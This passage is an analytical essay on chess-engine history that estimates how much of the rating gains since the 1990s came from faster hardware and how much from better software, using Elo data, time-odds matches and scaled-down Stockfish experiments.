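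The same jump seems to have come from both software and hardware, though it would be easy to credit hardware alone. All the progress at the top of SSDF's list between 2007 and 2012 came at the end of 2008, when SSDF moved to faster computers and added Deep Rybka 3. The engine also produced large jumps on the CCRL and CEGT lists, where the hardware had not changed. Grace found that SSDF's jump exceeded the jumps on those lists by roughly the 120 points that the average program gained from the new computers.

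Her figure of one half depends on how fast computers improved. For hardware to contribute 25 of the 50 points gained each year, at 60 points per doubling, computer speed would have to double every 2.4 years. Hyatt's thousandfold speed-up in 15 years is a doubling every 1.5 years. At that pace, hardware would account for 40 of the 50 points, or 80%. Its share would fall to one half only if each doubling added about 38 points.

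Across all six fields she studied, Grace estimated the gains from better algorithms at 50 to 100% of the gains from hardware, so software's share of the combined gains was between a third and a half. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this range "with low confidence" and adds no new chess data.

### A regression on computing power

A much larger role for hardware seems to follow from Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They assembled 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, with results against humans up to 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship afterwards. They then fitted a line:

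rating = 1,078 + 242 · log₁₀(computing power)

A tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 242 rating points (standard error 16), or 73 points per doubling. Variation in computing power explains 88% of the variation in ratings. Thompson and colleagues attribute the remaining 12% to influences such as algorithmic improvement independent of computing power.

The 88% reflects better software as well as faster hardware, so it is not hardware's share of the progress. Computing power is the only explanatory variable in this regression, but programs in the sample that ran on faster machines usually had better software too. Suppose that a tenfold increase in computing power adds h points to an unchanged program, and that software adds another g points in the time computers take to become ten times as fast. The slope of the line is then h + g. If h is 166, which is 50 points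 per doubling, software supplies the other 76 points, or nearly a third. If both kinds of progress were perfectly steady, computing power would explain 100% of the variation, whatever the values of h and g.

The annual figures have the same problem. Computing power in the sample grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 powers of ten. At 242 points per power of ten, that growth corresponds to 34 of the 37.6 points by which programs improved each year, but those 34 points include whatever software contributed as computing power grew.

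Thompson and colleagues base their claim of cause and effect on engineers' experiments showing that more computing power improves performance, not on the regression. They add a caveat for chess after 1997, when the cost of the computers in use fell. Measuring the size of the effect requires varying computing power while keeping the program fixed, as Hyatt and Laskos did. Thompson and colleagues also cite the Deep Blue team's planning estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in computing power. If that held for a fixed program over the whole period, software would account for 42 of the 242 points, or 17%.

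Adding the year as a second variable would help only a little, because year and computing power rose together. Programs from different dates with equal computing power are more informative. Hyatt's two versions of Crafty are such a pair, and they differ by 360 points, twice the typical error of 180 points around the fitted line.

### Which change comes first?

Even perfect measurements would not settle the shares. Take invented ratings for an old and a new engine, each on an old and a new computer:

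| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old engine | 2300 | 2900 |
| New engine | 2600 | 3400 |

The total rise is 1,100 points, and software's share of it depends on whether the computer or the engine is upgraded first. If the computer is upgraded first, it adds 600 points and the new engine then adds 500, so software's share is 45%. If the engine is upgraded first, it adds 300 points and the new computer then adds 800, so software's share is 27%. Both calculations use the same four ratings, which nobody disputes.

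The two answers differ because the new engine gains more from the new computer than the old engine does. One can measure this interaction from the four ratings:

3400 − 2900 − 2600 + 2300 = 200 points

These 200 points appear only when both changes are present, so whichever change is added second gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders gives hardware 700 points and software 400, or 36% of the total. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats the two causes alike, and its shares add up to the whole, but splitting the 200 points equally is a convention that no chess match could test.

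In *Hardware vs Software*, a discussion from the winter of 2008–09, programmers saw the difficulty of separating hardware gains from software gains. Don, who then sided with Hyatt, suggested that null-move search and late move reductions need a certain search depth before they help much, and asked whether their gain belonged to the hardware or the software. Another participant, michiguel, replied, "Neither! That is a synergistic effect". Uri Blass doubted that the effect was important, because both methods work at every time control.

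Hyatt's Crafty figures count the hardware change first and the software change second, because he measured the gain from speed on the old version and the gain from the new version on modern machines. To count in the other order, he would have needed version 23.4's rating at 1995 speeds. If the new version gains more from each doubling of speed than the old one, as in the invented example, the reverse order would attribute even less than a third of the total gain to software.

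SSDF tested some pairs of engine versions on the same two computers, which gives real ratings for all four combinations. In the SSDF list of December 2014, reproduced in a reply to Constance, Shredder 5.32 is rated 2608 on a 450 MHz processor and 2662 on a 1,200 MHz one, and Shredder 7.0 is rated 2690 and 2765. Software contributed 103 of the 157 points (66%) if the computer changes first and 82 (52%) if the engine does. The difference between these, the interaction, is 21 points, with a margin of error of about 47. It is 36 points for two versions of Deep Fritz, −19 for Gandalf and −27 for Chess Tiger, all within their margins of error, so the interaction could easily be zero over a hardware step this small. Over a thousandfold step, two engines that differed by 20 points in their gain per doubling would end up with an interaction of 200 points, but the list has no comparable set of ratings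 for a step that large.

### From shares to time odds

Some people gave the weaker software a faster computer and saw which side won, which avoided the conversion into Elo shares. *Komodo 8* (Silver, September 2014) describes one such match. Silver had heard two strong players, one a grandmaster, say that engines had improved over the previous ten years only because computers had. He ran the Komodo 8 engine on a 2013 smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a 2006 engine, on a quad-core i7. To compare the devices, he timed Komodo on both and found that the phone took about 50 times as long to search to depth 20.

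The engines played six games from three starting positions, playing each position once with each colour. Each engine had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Komodo won four games and drew two. A score of 5 out of 6 implies a lead of 280 points, but six games are far too few to measure it. If the engines were equally strong, Komodo would still win all of four decisive games one time in sixteen.

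The match is much stronger evidence against the claim that prompted it. The handicap, a factor of 50, is 5.6 doublings, or about 340 points at 60 per doubling. If software had not improved, Komodo should have scored less than one point out of six. CCRL's single-processor ratings also make its victory plausible. They put Komodo 8 ahead of Shredder 9, the predecessor of Deep Shredder 10, by 507 points, which would leave a lead of roughly 170 after the handicap.

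Silver worked for ChessBase, which sells Komodo, and he entered the moves by hand. A reader raised a more serious objection, asking whether a 2006 program could make efficient use of a 2014 processor. Silver had measured the factor of 50 with Komodo, and Shredder may have gained less from the desktop. In his survey, Regan cites the match as evidence that heavy pruning works despite the moves it overlooks.

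Taken at face value, the result means that Komodo needed no more than a fiftieth of Shredder's computing power to play at least as well. The required computing power therefore halved at least once every 1.4 years, on average, over eight years. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how many rating points each doubling of computing power adds, and it doesn't depend on whether one counts the hardware or the software change first. It applies only at the strength Shredder reached on the i7.

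Others had proposed matches of this kind during the earlier argument. Blass suggested running Rybka 3 on a computer from 2000 against a program from 2000 or earlier on a then-current computer. In *The future of computer chess*, syzygy (2025) still used time odds to argue for software, asserting that Stockfish before NNUE would crush the best engines of 2005 even if they had 1,000 times as long to think.

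The interaction remains when engines are compared at a fixed strength. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano expected typical measures of software progress to fall between the results of his two tests and to depend on the hardware chosen for the measurement. For the invented engines, suppose the new computer is 1,024 times as fast as the old one, so the old engine gains 60 points per doubling of speed and the new engine gains 80. On the old computer, the new engine needs 3.75 halvings to drop from 2600 to the old engine's 2300, a compute ratio of about 13. On the new computer, the old engine needs 8.3 doublings to rise from 2900 to the new engine's 3400, a compute ratio of about 320.

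## How little computing power does a later engine need to match the best of the 1990s?

IBM built Deep Blue from 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 special-purpose chess chips. *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The complete machine ran well below the combined speed of its chips. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov* (*Byte*, 1997) reports a 4,000-fold increase over the project's first machine, which searched 50,000 positions per second, so Deep Blue searched about 200 million. Chessmaster 5000, a leading PC program of the time, searched 15,000 to 20,000 positions per second.

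Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5, which implies a lead of 58 rating points. If one of its wins had been a loss, it would have trailed by 58, so AI Impacts warns that the match does not prove Deep Blue had the higher rating. Scaled-down tests therefore usually target Kasparov's own rating of about 2850. On SSDF's list, no engine passed the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902.

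### Hippke's experiments with Stockfish 8

Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. "Hardware overhang" is available computing power that existing programs use badly. Hippke limited the number of nodes Stockfish 8 could search and had it play about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and older engines whose ratings fixed the scale. He then used old benchmarks to convert the node limits to MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and matched each MIPS figure to the year a PC of that speed appeared.

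Stockfish 8's rating dropped to 2850 at 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, delivers about 70 MIPS. An ordinary desktop computer running this 2016 software could therefore have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. On a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC processor in 1997, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3000. Hippke estimated the largest gap between Stockfish 8 and earlier PC programs at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. The gap was smaller on the slowest machines, and he guessed that on a 486 it would never exceed three orders of magnitude, even with future engines.

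Hippke estimated the error in computing power at perhaps 20% and certainly less than 50%, which looks too optimistic. In a reply below the post, he cited speeds for Stockfish 9 on two processors. A Ryzen 1800, at 304,510 MIPS, searched 14.4 million nodes per second, or 47 nodes per million instructions. A 150 MHz Pentium, at 282 MIPS, searched 5,626 nodes per second, or 20 per million instructions. (His reply swapped these two ratios.) Old processors therefore searched less than half as many nodes per instruction, so converting through MIPS overstates their strength at chess. Correcting for this would move the date later by two or three years.

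Hippke repeated the exercise in July 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using the series of halvings described earlier. This time he skipped MIPS and looked up how fast Stockfish ran on old PCs:

| Processor | Year | Nodes per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 |
| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 |

Stockfish 8 now reached Kasparov's level in 1997, and contemporary PC engines in about 2006. Hippke considered the new dates closer to reality.

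The two lowest speeds are probably for Stockfish 6, not Stockfish 8. They match figures that hammerklavier posted in 2017 in *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, after trying for two years to run Stockfish on such machines and succeeding only with version 6. His first post gives 1,000 nodes per second for a 33 MHz 486, but his later screenshots show about 2,000 for that processor and 1,000 for a 386. The Pentium reached 6,200 to 7,400. The 1995 speed is therefore fairly reliable, but the 1989 one could easily be off by a factor of two.

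### How the date depends on thinking time

An engine must search a certain number of nodes per move to reach a given rating, and the time this takes depends on the processor. The year when hardware became fast enough therefore depends on how many seconds the engine is allowed per move. By interpolation from Hippke's results, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850, which would take 13 seconds on the 75 MHz Pentium.

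| Thinking time per move | Speed needed for 2850, nodes per second | Slowest processor listed above that is fast enough |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 second | 83,000 | Pentium III, 500 MHz (1999) |
| 22.5 seconds | 3,700 | Pentium, 75 MHz (1995) |
| 3 minutes | 460 | 386DX, 33 MHz (1989) |

Hippke asked when hardware became fast enough for "a usual tournament", where players average about three minutes per move, but his baseline rating comes from games at 22.5 seconds per move. He did not state the thinking time behind the year axis of his graph. He gave two of its fixed points: about 200,000 nodes per second in 2000, and 100 million in 2022, which he set by hand. If speed grew by the same percentage every year, a 1997 computer searched 86,000 nodes per second and needed one second for a move at Kasparov's level. Interpolating between the measured Pentium and Pentium III instead gives 28,000 nodes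 per second and three seconds. Either way, the 1997 date seems to be based on far less thinking time than a tournament allows.

This matters because the older PC engines on the same graph earned their SSDF ratings at tournament speed. With three minutes per move for both sides, Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on a computer from about 1989, if that computer had enough memory. Its lead over programs of the time would then be more than 15 years rather than nine.

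Algorithmic progress can be measured as a ratio of computing power instead of in years. In Hippke's history of PC programs, Shredder 9 passed the human level in 2005 on a 1,200 MHz Athlon. If that processor was 2.4 times as fast as the 500 MHz Pentium III, as their clock speeds suggest, Stockfish could have searched about 55 million nodes on it in three minutes. Stockfish 8 needs 83,000 nodes to reach the same level, so the compute ratio is about 660. This agrees with Hippke's original figure of two to three orders of magnitude, but it treats SSDF and CCRL ratings as interchangeable, and a mismatch of 100 points could change the ratio by a factor of two.

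The old engine in this ratio dates from 2005 because no PC program of the 1990s played at 2850. The ratio therefore covers 11 years of software progress, during which the computing power needed to reach Kasparov's level halved about every 1.2 years. Deep Blue is the only 1990s machine that can be compared at that level. It searched 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in three minutes, which is over 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs. But Deep Blue used custom circuits to search them, so this ratio of positions does not measure computing power in the same way.

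### The 1995 champion

Fritz, Christiano's preferred old engine, is a lower target and ran on ordinary hardware. Game AI Forum's *8th World Computer Chess Championship* lists 24 programs that played five rounds in May 1995. Running on a 90 MHz Pentium, Fritz scored 4 points, tied with Star Socrates, and won the play-off. A chess column from the following week, *02 June 1995* (1995), names 13 other programs that used the same kind of Pentium. Five rounds are too few to prove that Fritz was the best of them.

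In a December 2021 forum comment, Christiano summarised graphs that Hippke had made for this comparison. He concluded that modern software would have won the 1995 championship with about one-fiftieth of the computing power that the winner, Fritz, used. The modern engine was Stockfish 8, which predates NNUE. A 50-fold reduction between 1995 and 2016 means the computing power needed to match Fritz halved every 3.7 years, about a third of the pace at Kasparov's level.

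Neither of them had published a write-up by then. The comment does not give the number of games, the memory settings or the rating assigned to Fritz. Christiano thought the championship's time control was similar to the short one in Stockfish's own tests, 10 seconds per side plus 0.1 seconds per move. The play-off started five hours after the final round, so the championship games were probably much longer. It is also unclear whether Fritz itself played in the experiment. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke explains that versions before Fritz 7 (2001) used a proprietary interface and that he found no way to connect them to his testing tool.

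Hippke turned instead to Rebel 6, which allows a rough check on the factor of 50. Rebel 6 had a rating of 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium in SSDF's list of December 1996. According to Hippke's table, Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with about 16,000 nodes per move. Scaling up from the 75 MHz model, Stockfish 8 would search 7,400 to 8,900 nodes per second on a 90 MHz Pentium, so it would need about two seconds per move. Rebel had about three minutes per move, which gives a compute ratio of roughly 90. If Rebel could have earned the same rating in 22.5 seconds per move, the figure Hippke seems to have assumed, the ratio would be only about 11.

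Christiano's figure of 50 lies between these. An error in the ratings would matter less than the thinking time, because Stockfish 8's strength changes so quickly at this end of its curve that raising the target by 100 points increases the nodes it needs by less than half. The node counts are less certain, because Hippke controlled them by limiting the engine to a few milliseconds per move.

Hippke also played Rebel 6 directly against a slowed Stockfish 13, from 2021. The two were about equal when Rebel had 21 seconds per move and Stockfish had 0.026, a ratio of 800. He did not report the number of games. Rebel ran on a laptop processor roughly 90 times as fast as the old Pentium, so it played well above its 1996 strength, and Stockfish 13 benefited from NNUE. The ratio of 800 therefore can't replace the 50 for 1995.

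### Matches on slow hardware

A few people have tried later engines on slow devices, mostly for fun. In a 2016 thread started by Vinvin, *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, a forum member called bnemias described a match between Stockfish 6 and M-Chess, a strong PC program of the early 1990s. Stockfish ran at 5,000 nodes per second on a small device that bnemias considered very close to a 50 MHz 486. M-Chess ran at 300,000 nodes per second, about 150 times its speed on a real 50 MHz 486. Stockfish still scored 12.5 out of 14, which is far too lopsided to be luck, even in such a short match. Stockfish 6 therefore needed less than 1/150 of M-Chess's computing power to match it at this level, which was again higher than any M-Chess reached in its own time.

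MikeB, in the same thread, modified Stockfish to use 1/2,400 of its normal thinking time, to imitate a 33 MHz 486. It scored 27.5 out of 40 against Zappa 1.1, which CCRL rates at 2604, for a performance of 2722 ± 90. Stockfish probably searched for much longer than he intended, so this result is hard to believe as a measurement of computing power. The games allowed a minute per side plus a second per move, so Stockfish should have had about a millisecond per move, or 2,000 nodes at the speed MikeB's setting implies. In Hippke's test, Stockfish 8 reached only 1903 with twice as many nodes. MikeB's published games, which used an even more restrictive setting, record 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for most of Stockfish's moves.

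All these ratings come from games between engines, and evidence against strong humans on weak hardware is scarce. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* reports that the HIARCS engine, running on a 528 MHz phone, won nine games and drew one at a tournament in Buenos Aires, for a performance rating of 2938. Its opponents averaged 2427, and none was rated above 2522. A second draw instead of a win would have lowered the performance rating to about 2810. The result shows that a phone could easily win against a field with three grandmasters, but it is weak evidence about a match with Kasparov. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) notes that few tournaments still admitted computers.

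Without such tests, experienced people disagree widely. In *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* (2020), MikeB estimated that Stockfish needs 80,000 to 150,000 nodes per second to play like a grandmaster. Milos called this a joke and put the figure at 3,000 or less. Neither specified the thinking time. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on Komodo, estimated with reasonable confidence that Komodo could hold its own against Magnus Carlsen in a rapid game while using one thread of a modern processor and 1/300 of Carlsen's time.

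### Engines built for small computers

Stockfish is probably not the best engine for the scaled-down test, since its developers tune it for longer searches. Hippke thought that running it unchanged on old hardware might be inefficient by a factor of a few. In the same 2020 discussion, Kaufman suggested Komodo instead, writing that it becomes stronger than Stockfish below about ten plies. In his quick tests on a fairly fast machine, Komodo and Stockfish 11 broke even at 15 milliseconds per move, when both searched between 11 and 12 plies. According to hammerklavier, Stockfish 7 reached about 12 plies in the opening with 180,000 nodes. It would search far less deeply with the 16,000 nodes that match Rebel's old rating, and Kaufman expected Komodo to be stronger at such depths. A test with Komodo might therefore give a ratio above 50 for 1995, but Kaufman did not measure how much computing power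 the switch would save.

Neural networks might help too. In October 2020, DrCliche argued in the thread on old PCs that a version of NNUE shrunk to fit the hardware would probably be the best evaluation in any era. Nobody there had built one, and Stockfish's own network was too big for the memory of a typical 486. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a much larger network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 in Hippke's first experiment.

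A better evaluation can't make up for having almost no search. Mephisto Gideon, a 1993 program rated 2445, won all eight games against Stockfish with NNUE when Stockfish looked only one ply ahead. mwyoung ran the match to test Milos's claim, in the same thread, that Stockfish would play at 2400 under that restriction. Stockfish searched about 4,000 nodes per move and Gideon about 15 million on a modern computer. These conditions heavily favoured Gideon, but the result shows that the saving in computation has a limit at this level of play.

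More recent work has not filled the gap. In 2023, hammerklavier's *My Stockfish Setup!!! 486 dx 75mhz Video!* showed Stockfish 6 running on a real 75 MHz 486 with 12 megabytes of memory and Windows 95. The engine searched about 1,000 nodes per second, but hammerklavier gave no match results. At three minutes per move, that speed would be enough for a rating near 3000 on Stockfish 8's curve. In 2025, participants in the discussion with syzygy considered porting a modern engine to the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, and concluded that they would probably have to rewrite the search because the machine's stack is tiny.

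The same discussion mentions the winner of a TCEC event for engines of about four kilobytes. The engine would take up almost none of a 1995 PC's memory, but its CCRL rating of 3151 comes from modern processors. Playing it against Fritz or Rebel at the speed of a 90 MHz Pentium would be an easy way to find out whether it does better against them than Stockfish does.

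## How much computing power does an old engine need to match a later one?

No one seems to have increased a 1990s engine's computing power until it matched a later engine. Experimenters have instead either played the two at equal time and measured how badly the old engine lost, or slowed the later engine until the games became close. Older engines have matched later ones running near their normal speed only when the two were less than ten years apart, and only in fast games.

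### Getting an old engine to play

Hippke used Rebel 6 in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* after failing to connect early versions of Fritz to his testing tool. An earlier Rebel had won the 1992 world championship, and its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted Rebel 6 to the modern protocol. Rebel 6 still needed a go-between program that used some of its clock time, so Hippke let it overrun its clock by up to a second. He also had to set its memory in a separate configuration file.

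The bigger problem was that Rebel lost all 1,000 games Hippke ran overnight. He expected one draw in 2,199 games, and 15 days of computing to collect ten draws, based on the 1,129-point gap between the engines' published ratings. At that gap, the standard formula gives Rebel a score of 0.0015 per game, or one draw in about 333 games, so he overestimated the wait more than sixfold.

Giving the old engine extra time makes the games closer but very long. In *harware vs software advances*, from September 2010, Don described matching Genius 3, from 1994, against RobboLito, one of the strongest engines of 2010, on the same hardware. Genius was the only program from 1994 or earlier that he could run. He first gave Genius 24 times as much time as RobboLito, then raised the ratio because RobboLito kept winning. At 1,000 to 1, RobboLito had 30 seconds for 100 moves and Genius had more than eight hours.

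When Don posted, RobboLito had not lost a game and had won both games at 500 to 1. The first game at 1,000 to 1 was unfinished, and Don thought Genius had the better position. Two wins are weak evidence, since an engine that is only as strong as its opponent wins two decisive games in a row one time in four. Don accepted that he could never play enough games. A hundred games at the longest odds could take a month on one processor core.

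### Rebel 6 against Stockfish 13

Later in 2021, Hippke rented a cloud server and ran 18 games at a time, with one core and 128 megabytes of memory per engine. After 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel had 18 draws and no wins. He reported a gap of 941 ± 63 points. Rebel scored 9 points and Stockfish 1,902, so the formula gives

400 · log₁₀(1,902 / 9) = 930

The 11-point difference is unimportant because the estimate depends on so few draws. Chance could easily have produced 11 draws or 28, which would put the gap at about 1,020 or 850 points.

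Even that range assumes that the 1,911 games were independent, which is doubtful. Rebel had White in all 18 draws. Even if Rebel were twice as likely to draw with White as with Black, this would happen in only about one in 1,500 such matches. Hippke used no opening book, so some games may have repeated others. The overnight run is also hard to reconcile with this match. At its draw rate, Rebel should have drawn about nine of the first 1,000 games. Repeated games could explain both results, although the overnight run was on a different computer and may have used Stockfish 14.

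Another match suggests that a direct contest between a strong and a weak engine can exaggerate the gap between them. CCRL rated Stockfish 10 ahead of Houdini 1.5a, a leading engine of 2011, by 277 rating points. At that gap, Houdini should have scored about 9 out of 52 in their match, but it scored 1.5. A forum member suspected a fault in the test, partly because Houdini had spent six minutes on one move and reached only depth 22. Lejeune (2019), in *Retrospect Match*, then played 128 games on his own computer, using a slightly newer Stockfish. Houdini drew nine and lost the rest, which implies a gap of 575 ± 132 rating points, about twice the gap in CCRL's ratings.

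### How much of the gap did hardware close?

Hippke used the Rebel match to estimate how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from software. He subtracted 941 from a rating of 3630 for Stockfish 13 at 17.5 million nodes per move, which gives Rebel 2689 on a modern processor. Rebel's SSDF rating on a 90 MHz Pentium was 2415. Hardware therefore accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the modern machine, or 23%, and software for the other 77%.

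This calculation subtracts a gap measured in a direct match from a rating based on many opponents. If the measured gap was 300 points too large, as it seems to have been for Houdini, Rebel's modern rating would be about 2990 and hardware's share would double to 47%.

Hippke asked why 200 times as much computing power had added only 274 points, or 36 per doubling, and attributed this to diminishing returns. But the factor of 200 comes from dividing 17.5 million nodes per move by 90,000, his figure for Rebel on the Pentium, and the 90,000 looks wrong. According to the SSDF list of April 1995, reproduced in Pribut (1995), in *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ [2/3]*, all games allowed two hours for 40 moves. At three minutes per move, Rebel would have searched only 500 nodes per second.

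Other programs of the time were much faster. Hyatt's Crafty searched about 20,000 nodes per second on the same processor. In a reply to Kappler (1997), one programmer reported 150,000 nodes per second for an experimental program with most of its chess knowledge removed. Rebel may have counted nodes differently, but it seems unlikely that it was about 40 times slower than Crafty. Hippke's figure of 90,000 nodes would fit a speed of 4,000 nodes per second and 22.5 seconds per move, the thinking time he used in his other calculations.

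A factor of 200 is reasonable for the difference in processor speed. Stockfish ran at 1.5 million nodes per second on one core of the cloud server, and would run at 7,400 to 8,900 on the Pentium. But Rebel had only about 12 seconds per move on the server, the time it takes to search 17.5 million nodes there, compared with three minutes in the SSDF games. Its computing power per move therefore rose only about 13-fold. A gain of 274 points from that increase is 74 points per doubling, which is close to the usual rule of thumb, so the small gain needs no special explanation.

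Even the 12 seconds is uncertain, because Hippke's clock settings gave each side 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, an average of 2.1 seconds per move. One core would search 3.2 million nodes in that time, not 17.5 million. If these settings are right, 3630 is too high a rating for Stockfish in this match. At 40 to 73 points per doubling, its rating and Rebel's should both be 100 to 180 points lower, and the gain from hardware would be only 90 to 170 points.

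The 23% also depends on counting the hardware change first. To count it last, one needs a rating for Stockfish 13 on the Pentium, which nobody has measured. A rough estimate is possible from the point at which a slowed Stockfish 13 equalled Rebel in Hippke's earlier test. Stockfish then had 20,000 nodes per move, so one can assign it Rebel's modern rating of 2689. In Hippke's table for Stockfish 8, from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, going from 20,000 to 90,000 nodes adds about 370 points. That puts Stockfish 13 at about 3060 on the Pentium:

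| | 90 MHz Pentium | Modern processor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 2689 |
| Stockfish 13 | about 3060 (rough estimate) | 3630 |

Hardware contributes about 570 points, or 47% of the total, when it is counted after software. This estimate uses Hippke's figure of 90,000 nodes per move and doesn't account for how slowly a Pentium would run a neural network. With three minutes per move, Stockfish would search about 1.4 million nodes on the Pentium, and the same method gives hardware only 220 points, or 18%. The share falls because Stockfish would then search only 12 times as many nodes per move on the faster computer as on the Pentium. Dividing the gain fairly between hardware and software would require all four ratings at the same thinking time.

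### What Rebel would need to catch up

Rebel equalled the slowed Stockfish 13 at a factor of 800, which corresponds to 16 million nodes per move for Rebel and 20,000 for Stockfish. Hippke seems to have calculated both node counts from the laptop's speed of 750,000 nodes per second, so the factor is a ratio of thinking times. This is more useful than a ratio of node counts, because programs do not all count nodes the same way. In the discussion with Kappler, Hyatt explained that Crafty counted every position it reached by making a move, while another programmer had originally counted only the positions his program evaluated.

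The factor of 800 applies when Stockfish has only a fortieth of a second per move. With equal time, Rebel is about 930 points weaker than Stockfish 13. If each doubling of computing power adds 70 points, Rebel needs 13 doublings to catch up, or about 10,000 times the computing power. If each doubling adds 40 points, it needs 23, or about 10 million times the computing power. If Stockfish had 2.1 seconds per move, Rebel would need about six hours per move in the first case and eight months in the second. Even the larger figure may be too low, since Rebel's strength could level off before it catches up.

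### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, with a stated range of 30 to 35. He played games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that the result would also hold for longer ones. He recommended at least 100 games for a useful result but did not say how many he played.

If he played 100 games and half were draws, the margin of error would be about 48 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on CCRL's list. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so each doubling adds about 76 points, and a 48-point margin means the true factor could be anywhere from 20 to 50. Narrowing that range to between 30 and 35 would take several thousand games.

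In a second test, Hippke gave Stockfish 3 a fixed 10 million nodes per move and reduced Stockfish 13's allowance until the two engines played equally well, at 375,000 nodes. He called this a factor of 30, though the ratio is closer to 27. This agrees with the first result, but he played only ten games.

Hippke also compared the software gain with the improvement in hardware. A good consumer processor ran Stockfish at 10 million nodes per second in 2013 and at 78 million in 2021, about eight times as fast. Eight times the computing power raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, which is 50% of the 379-point gap on CCRL's list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, where versions play each other. The remaining 190 points on CCRL's scale would have to come from two more doublings, which would mean that returns increase rather than diminish. Sampling error or the mixture of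 rating scales could explain this.

Hippke concluded that hardware's share of the improvement shrinks over longer periods, because it was 50% here and 23% for Rebel. But the 50% uses the rating gap on CCRL's list, while most of Rebel's gap comes from a direct match. If the gap here is taken from Stockfish's own matches, hardware's share falls to 30%, and the trend nearly disappears. The compute ratio doesn't require choosing between rating scales. Over the eight years, better software was equivalent to five doublings of computing power, and hardware provided three.

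### Fruit with a thousand times as long

A 2020 version of Stockfish clearly beat Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, in a match where Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, which implies a lead of 151 rating points, with a 95% range of about 100 to 210. Roman Zhukov originally posted the result alongside the experiments of Drost (2020), in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move*. In the 2025 debate over software progress, syzygy cited the match as evidence that Stockfish would crush the best engines of 2005, but "crush" is too strong, since Fruit scored 29.5 points out of 100.

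Zhukov used a development version of Stockfish from April 2020, before NNUE. Stockfish had 8 seconds per game plus 0.04 seconds per move, while Fruit had 140 minutes plus 40 seconds. Fruit actually used about 1,100 times as much time as Stockfish. It also searched more nodes per second, so it searched nearly 1,500 times as many nodes per move (275 million compared with 187,000). Fruit had 256 megabytes for stored positions and Stockfish only 8, though participants in the 2025 debate still argued about how much Stockfish benefited from larger memories.

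This test scaled Stockfish down more than it scaled Fruit up. Zhukov chose Stockfish's time to imitate a computer that searches 1,000 nodes per second and has three minutes per move. Fruit averaged 157 seconds per move, roughly a tournament pace, on an Intel i5 760, a processor a few years newer than the engine.

Stockfish was still ahead at these odds, so the time ratio needed for an even match must be higher. On the curves for Stockfish 8 and Houdini 3, an engine searching 187,000 nodes per move loses 151 points if its nodes are cut by a factor of 2 to 2.3. Applying that factor to this match gives a time ratio of about 2,400. This is an estimate based on other engines' curves, and Zhukov did not test it.

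### Later matches

A more recent game, played in November 2025, had smaller time odds but a stronger opponent. A forum member gave Stockfish 1.9.1, from 2011, two hours against one minute for Stockfish 17.1. Both used 12 threads, and Stockfish 17.1 won. The forum member concluded that extra time would never make the old engine as strong as the best current ones, but one game isn't enough evidence for that. CCRL rates the two versions 496 points apart. At 62 points per doubling, Stockfish 1.9.1 would need 256 times as long to match Stockfish 17.1, so its loss with 120 times as long is unsurprising.

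The old engine's decisive mistake seems to have been a pawn move on which it spent nearly four minutes. When the forum member had it analyse the position again, it found a better move after three and a half minutes. When another participant ran it on six threads, it kept choosing the pawn move for almost 54 minutes. Engines that search with several threads can vary this much from run to run, which is another reason to play many games.

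The much larger matches between Stockfish 14 and 17 can be set beside the older results by calculating how long it took, on average, for the computing power needed to halve:

| Old engine | Later engine | Years apart | Time ratio at equality | Years per halving |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rebel 6 (1994) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 27 | 800 | 2.8 |
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish, April 2020 | 15 | about 2,400 (estimate) | 1.3 |
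| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | 8 | 32 | 1.6 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021), 10-second games | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 3.2 | about 6 | 1.2 |
| Stockfish 14 (2021), 60-second games | Stockfish 17 (2024) | 3.2 | about 16 | 0.8 |

Fruit came out 11 years after Rebel and was a much stronger program, yet it needed a larger multiple of Stockfish's time. The two matches were played at different levels, with Stockfish searching 187,000 nodes per move against Fruit and only 20,000 against Rebel.

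## Why does the answer change with the level of play chosen?

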